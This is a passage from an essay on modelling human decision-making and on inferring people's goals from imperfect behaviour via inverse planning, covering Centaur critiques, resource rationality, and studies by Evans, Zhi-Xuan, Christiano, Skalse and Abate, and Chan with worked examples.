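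Other critics doubt that Centaur is a model of thinking. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mental mechanisms. Centaur would probably predict any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that no human produced. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that comparing outputs alone can't show whether a system thinks. Anyone who treats similar behaviour as evidence of a similar mind has to defend that assumption, and the paper finds that Centaur's supporters have not.

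I think these criticisms are right about explanation, but such a predictor can still be useful. Peterson and colleagues used their network to find the problems where prospect theory failed, which led them to a better theory, and researchers could use Centaur in the same way.

An explanation becomes necessary when conditions change in ways the training data don't cover. A network trained on thousands of choices that people made without time pressure has no basis for predicting what they will do with only two seconds to choose. A model in which people draw samples one at a time predicts that they will draw fewer samples and choose less consistently. This prediction may be wrong, but it can be derived from the model before anyone has collected data under time pressure.

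### Why not simply describe the biases?

A researcher could also record people's heuristics and biases directly, without claiming that they are optimal. Prospect theory, for example, describes people as exaggerating small probabilities without explaining why that would be useful, and it still achieves 93% of the network's improvement. A descriptive theory doesn't need to assume how much effort thinking takes, or that evolution or learning has solved the intractable problem of finding the best heuristics. It also allows for simple mistakes, whereas a researcher who expects every bias to have a purpose may keep looking until some resource limit seems to justify it. Davis and Marcus accuse resource rationality of encouraging this.

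The main disadvantage of a description is that it may hold only for the conditions it was based on. Peterson and colleagues found that people exaggerated small probabilities much less than in earlier applications of prospect theory, partly because the study used more varied problems. The curve that describes how people treat probabilities therefore seems to depend on which problems a researcher includes, and prospect theory doesn't predict how it will change. Similarly, Lieder and Griffiths complain that psychologists have proposed so many heuristics that it is often hard to tell which one people will use in a new situation.

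A theory based on costs can make predictions about such changes. If we know only that people's estimates typically cover about 80% of the distance from the anchor to the right answer, we can't predict what will happen when they are in a hurry. In the model of anchoring, someone whose time becomes twice as valuable makes four adjustments instead of seven, and covers only 59% of the distance. Similarly, in the second spider experiment, one model with a cost per click predicted the order in which people would search in each environment, which no single heuristic could do.

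However, these predictions apply to people who have adapted to their new conditions, and adapting can take a long time. Kimele Persaud and colleagues give the example of a child who can't keep much in mind and therefore learns to search only for solutions close to the one she already has. As she grows up, her memory improves and a wider search would work better, but it isn't clear what would make her reconsider a habit that still works reasonably well. If she keeps the habit, an observer who had noted it would predict her behaviour better than one who calculated the best strategy for her improved memory.

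## What changes when the model is used to infer what people want?

An observer can also run a model of behaviour in reverse, starting from what a person did and working back to her goal. Machine-learning researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. Psychologists, who use it to model how people understand each other, call it inverse planning. The observer assumes a planner and applies Bayes' rule:

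$$P(R \mid \text{behaviour}) \;\propto\; P(\text{behaviour} \mid R, \text{planner}) \; P(R)$$

Here $P(R)$ is the probability the observer gave the reward function $R$ before seeing the behaviour. The other term on the right is the probability that the assumed planner would produce this behaviour if $R$ were the person's real goal. An error in the assumed planner therefore leads to an error about what the person wants.

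### Leaving without the keys

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) mentions people who lock themselves out because they neglect to bring their keys. Suppose a man sees his neighbour leave without her keys, and the door locks behind her. Before seeing this, he was 99% sure that she would want to get back in that evening. If she doesn't, perhaps because she is staying with her sister, she takes her keys half the time. If she does, the chance that she leaves them behind depends on how she plans.

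| Assumed planner | Chance of leaving the keys if she wants to get back in | Probability that she wants to get back in, given that she left them |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal and informed | 0 | 0% |
| Noisy-optimal | 0.005% | 0.9% |
| Sometimes looks only a few steps ahead | 4% | 89% |

The noisy-optimal row assumes that having the keys is worth 10 to her and that $\beta = 1$. In the last row, on 8% of mornings she thinks no further than catching her bus. The keys don't affect whether she catches it, so she leaves them behind on half of those mornings, or 4% of all mornings. The last column follows from Bayes' rule, which in this row compares $0.99 \times 0.04 = 0.0396$ with $0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.005$.

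If the man assumes an optimal, informed planner, he must conclude that she doesn't mind being locked out. Even if she spends the next hour trying the windows, he can't revise that conclusion, because he has given the alternative a probability of zero and Bayes' rule multiplies the new evidence by that zero. With the noisy-optimal rule he can still revise it, but he is now 99% sure of the wrong answer. Her behaviour would also make sense if she planned optimally but wrongly believed that her keys were in her bag, so he has to consider false beliefs as well as short-sighted plans.

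### False beliefs and temptation

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built an inference model that allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward $d$ steps away by $1 + kd$. The model jointly infers what a person likes, what she believes, how steeply she discounts and how noisy her choices are.

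In their main example, Alice sets off on the shortest path to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Another branch of the shop is closer to where she started, so her route was poor whichever food she wanted. Suppose $k = 1$, doughnuts are worth 10 to her and the café is worth 24. The closer branch is two steps away and the café five. At the start, the café seems worth $24/6 = 4$ and the nearest doughnuts $10/3 = 3.3$, so she heads for the café. After three steps she reaches the branch on her route, where doughnuts are worth 10 and the café, still two steps away, seems worth $24/3 = 8$.

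The same thing happens if the café is worth anything between 20 and 30. An observer who knows $k$ can therefore infer that Alice values the café two to three times as much as the doughnuts she ate. Another walker, Beth, has similar tastes but knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

To compare their observer with people, Evans and colleagues showed 50 participants three walks by the same person, two ending at the doughnut shop and one taking Beth's detour to the café. An observer that allows only for random errors infers that this person prefers doughnuts and treats the detour as an error. The new observer put the probability that the person preferred the café at 59%, and 54% of participants agreed that the person preferred it. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so participants may have been evenly split, but even that would be hard to explain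 if they simply counted choices.

When people had seen the walker favour the café before and knew that she was well informed, they rated temptation as the best explanation of both Alice's and Beth's routes. Without this background, people more often suggested that Alice hadn't known about the closer branch, or liked the second one better. The observer ranked these explanations above temptation too. Temptation explains Alice's walk only if the café's value falls within a narrow range, such as 20 to 30, while the other explanations work for many more values.

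### Inferring goals from unfinished plans

Alice and Beth have odd preferences about time, but they can still calculate any route. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, assume instead that the ability to plan is limited. Their simulated person explores a limited number of possible situations, follows the most promising partial plan, and then plans again. The limit varies at random, and very long searches are unlikely.

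Their method, sequential inverse plan search, works as follows:

1. The observer starts with a collection of guesses about the person's goal.
2. For each guess, it runs the limited planner to get a partial plan.
3. After each step the person takes, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the step.
4. It extends a plan only when the person has reached the end of it, and replaces guesses that have become very unlikely.

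The usual method has to work out a full policy for every possible goal in advance. In a maze with about 100,000 situations, this took an average of 154 seconds per observed step, compared with 0.86 seconds for the new method.

In the maze, the simulated person wants one of three gems, some of which are behind locked doors. Each key works only once, so a short-sighted planner may use its only key on the first of two doors and never reach the gem. The table shows how often each observer ranked the true goal first in the maze and three other tasks, after seeing three quarters of the behaviour.

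| Task | Possible goals | Limited planner | Noisy-optimal | Noisy-optimal with advance information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi journeys | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Maze with gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The ordinary noisy-optimal observer did no better than guessing in two tasks, largely because it could not finish its calculations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore also tested a version that was given in advance the situations the person would pass through. By this stage, that version ranked the true goal first more often than the limited planner in every task. The limited planner did better early on in three of the four tasks. After a quarter of the behaviour in the maze, for example, it was right 74% of the time, against 44% for the other version. So the limited planner's clearest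 advantages are speed and early recognition. The test also favoured the limited planner, because the same kind of planner had generated the imperfect behaviour. When five real people did the planning instead, it still ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in the spelling task.

### Do people allow for each other's mistakes?

In a small pilot, eight people watched ten journeys through the maze, six of which involved poor or failed plans, and guessed the goal as they watched. Their guesses correlated at 0.89 with the limited-planner observer's and at 0.51 with the noisy-optimal observer's.

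Alanqary and colleagues tested this more thoroughly and added two other kinds of mistake: a person can briefly confuse her goal with a similar one, or make a slip when carrying out a good plan. They designed 16 sequences of behaviour for each task, and analysed the judgements of 18 people for the maze and 27 for the spelling task. The full model's correlation with people's average judgements was 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 in the spelling task, higher than for any of the simpler models.

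Two cases show where the noisy-optimal observer goes wrong. In one, a player uses a key on the first door to the red gem and can no longer open the second. People recognised at once that the player wanted the red gem, but the noisy-optimal observer switched its inference to the yellow gem because it was the only one still within reach. This is the same mistake as concluding that the woman without keys doesn't want to go home. In the other case, a player stacks blocks to spell "paer". People inferred that the intended word was "pear", while the noisy-optimal observer favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves from there.

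The simpler rule did well in other cases. When a bad plan took only one or two moves to undo, treating the moves as random slips was enough. For pure slips in the maze, the noisy-optimal observer did slightly better than the full model. Planning limits matter most when a mistake lasts many moves or can't be undone.

These experiments show that people expect others to make such mistakes, but the researchers had built the mistakes into the behaviour. Participants also chose from a short list of possible goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) removes that list in the spelling task. Its observer model uses observations to propose words, such as "pink" when someone puts an "i" on an "n", and then tests them with a limited planner.

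### Why more data may not help

Researchers wrote the list of possible mistakes for each of these systems. Christiano argues in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that specifying these mistakes is the central difficulty. To isolate it, he assumes an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations. The observer only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants.

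A helper meant to do better than the person it helps must sometimes act differently from her. If it used a perfectly accurate model of her behaviour to imitate her, it would leave her keys behind as often as she does. To improve on her, it needs to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes. Researchers normally choose between models by how accurately they predict behaviour, but predictive accuracy isn't enough to identify the mistakes, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also implies.

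Writing the model of mistakes by hand may be no easier. Christiano doubts that a description of how people depart from rationality would be any simpler than a complete model of human behaviour. He thinks any principled answer to what the brain optimises would most likely be something like reproductive success, which is not what a helper should pursue. He thinks simple error models are good enough for narrow tasks such as driving, but not for designing a city or running a company.

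Christiano finds it reasonable to deal with the problem when it arises, but thinks that theoretical work can usefully begin earlier. A reader of his essay suggests that when someone's preference is unclear, a helper could protect her ability to choose, even if this satisfies her preferences less well. This works for the woman without keys, since she can still go to her sister's if the helper unlocks the door. But the helper has to realise that her preference is unclear, and the neighbour who assumed noisy-optimal choice was 99% sure of what she wanted.

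Another reply is to learn people's biases from data, as Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to do in 2019. According to *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), the benefit was very limited, which Shah's team attributed to the neural network they used for planning. A more modest reply is that the model of people's mistakes doesn't have to be exactly right. Whether that holds depends on how much harm a slightly wrong model does.

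### Which wrong assumptions are harmless?

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) consider an observer who has unlimited data but assumes the wrong planner. They work out mathematically when the inferred reward function is still certain to have the same optimal policies as the real one.

An observer who assumes the noisy-optimal rule will infer the right optimal policies as long as the person takes the best action most often in every situation and takes every other action at least occasionally. An observer who assumes an optimal planner never has this guarantee. If the neighbour assumes the noisy-optimal rule and watches for years, he sees the woman take her keys on 96% of the mornings before she comes home, and correctly infers that she wants them.

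However, he will misjudge how much she wants them. With $\beta = 1$, a rate of 96% implies that the keys are worth $\ln(0.96/0.04) = 3.2$ to her, but they are worth 10. If she had to give up either her keys or something worth 5, he would advise her to give up the keys. The observer can be sure of ranking all policies correctly only if he is right about everything except possibly $\beta$.

The guarantee also does not cover people who usually choose the worse action. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An observer who assumes noisy-optimal choice will conclude that this person prefers to smoke, no matter how long he watches.

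Reward inference isn't robust to an error in the discount factor $\gamma$ either, whichever standard planner is used. Suppose an observer assumes $\gamma = 0.5$ for a student who can study for an exam that takes place one step later. Adding a bonus of 500 for studying and a penalty of 1,000 at the exam to her reward function changes none of the predicted choices, since $500 - 0.5 \times 1{,}000 = 0$. Her behaviour therefore can't rule out the altered reward function. But if her real discount factor is 0.51, the two amounts add up to −10, and the same reward function makes studying a very bad choice. Observers face a similar problem if they are wrong about what the person's actions lead to.

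In 2022, Skalse and Abate assumed that a nearly correct discount factor, $\gamma$, would give a nearly correct answer. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that nothing guarantees this. They measure the error on a scale from 0, where the inferred and true reward functions rank all policies the same way, to 1. Any mistake in $\gamma$, however small, can produce an error of about 0.5, which means the inferred goals have little to do with the real ones. Published estimates of how people discount vary widely, so observers can't expect to get $\gamma$ exactly right.

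Small errors in the observations can be just as harmful. With $\beta = 2$, someone chooses tea 50.05% of the time if she likes it better than coffee by 0.001, and 49.95% of the time if she likes coffee better by the same amount. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the observed frequency can therefore reverse the inferred preference.

I think these results are less alarming than they sound, because they describe worst cases. An observer who considers only plausible reward functions would never propose a bonus of 500 for an evening of study. Skalse and Abate agree that such restrictions might help, provided that they don't exclude the person's real goals. The mistake about tea counts as severe because their measure ignores how strong preferences are, but someone who barely cares loses almost nothing by getting the wrong drink. Still, the proofs are another reason the observer needs some prior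 knowledge of what people are likely to want.

### When mistakes reveal more than perfect choices

Chan and colleagues used simulations to measure the effect of wrong assumptions, because nobody knows a real person's reward function, so answers inferred from real people couldn't have been checked. They created eight kinds of imperfect planner by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. For example, one looks only a few steps ahead, and another exaggerates the chance of good outcomes.

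When the observer treated systematic mistakes as random noise, its inferences were often very poor. In some cases it would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial beliefs, like the neighbour who went from 99% sure of the right answer to 99% sure of the wrong one. In many cases, an observer that assumed the right kind of mistake but the wrong degree still did better than one that assumed random noise. An observer that assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness also did better than one that assumed none. These results give some support to the modest reply to Christiano, although someone still has to identify the kind of mistake.

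An observer who knows exactly how a person plans can often learn more about what she wants if her planning is flawed than if it is optimal. An optimal student with $\gamma = 0.5$ studies every evening whether the exam is worth 3 or 10, so her behaviour doesn't reveal which. A noisy-optimal student with $\beta = 2$ skips studying on 27% of evenings if the exam is worth 3, but almost never if it is worth 10. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems optimal behaviour reveals nothing about the person's goals, while noisy-optimal behaviour reveals them completely.

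Short-sightedness can help in the same way. In one simulated grid, a large reward lies far away and a smaller one, worth either 1 or 0, lies nearby. A perfect planner always goes for the large reward, but a short-sighted one takes the small reward if it is worth 1, which reveals its value. In a driving simulation with four possible goals, identifying the goal takes 2 bits of information. A simulated driver that planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever its goal, so its behaviour revealed less than 0.01 bits about that goal. One that planned three steps ahead revealed about 1 bit, because it went off the road to overtake when its goal gave enough weight to speed.

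In small random environments, seven of the eight kinds of mistake could make behaviour more informative about what the agent wants, but only when present to the right degree. Extreme versions often made it less informative. The benefit also disappears if the observer has the wrong model of how the agent plans, as is normal with real people.

One way to find a better planner is to study people in tasks where the goal is known. In the 2026 airline experiment, for example, travellers behaved as if they drew a single hypothesis at the start of each route. Suppose 90% of travellers care only about punctuality, and the other 10% always fly with Summit because they like it. A traveller books Summit even though she has good reason to be 80% confident that Ascend is more punctual. If the observer assumes that she weighs all the evidence, he must conclude that she is one of the 10%. If he assumes a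 single draw, there is a 64% chance that she cares only about punctuality. Given the same evidence, 18% of all travellers ($0.9 \times 0.2$) would care only about punctuality and book Summit, compared with the 10% who always book it, and $0.18 / 0.28 \approx 0.64$. But to use this planner for career choices, the observer has to assume that people make the same kind of mistake there as with invented airlines. He can't check this against their careers unless he already knows what they want from them.
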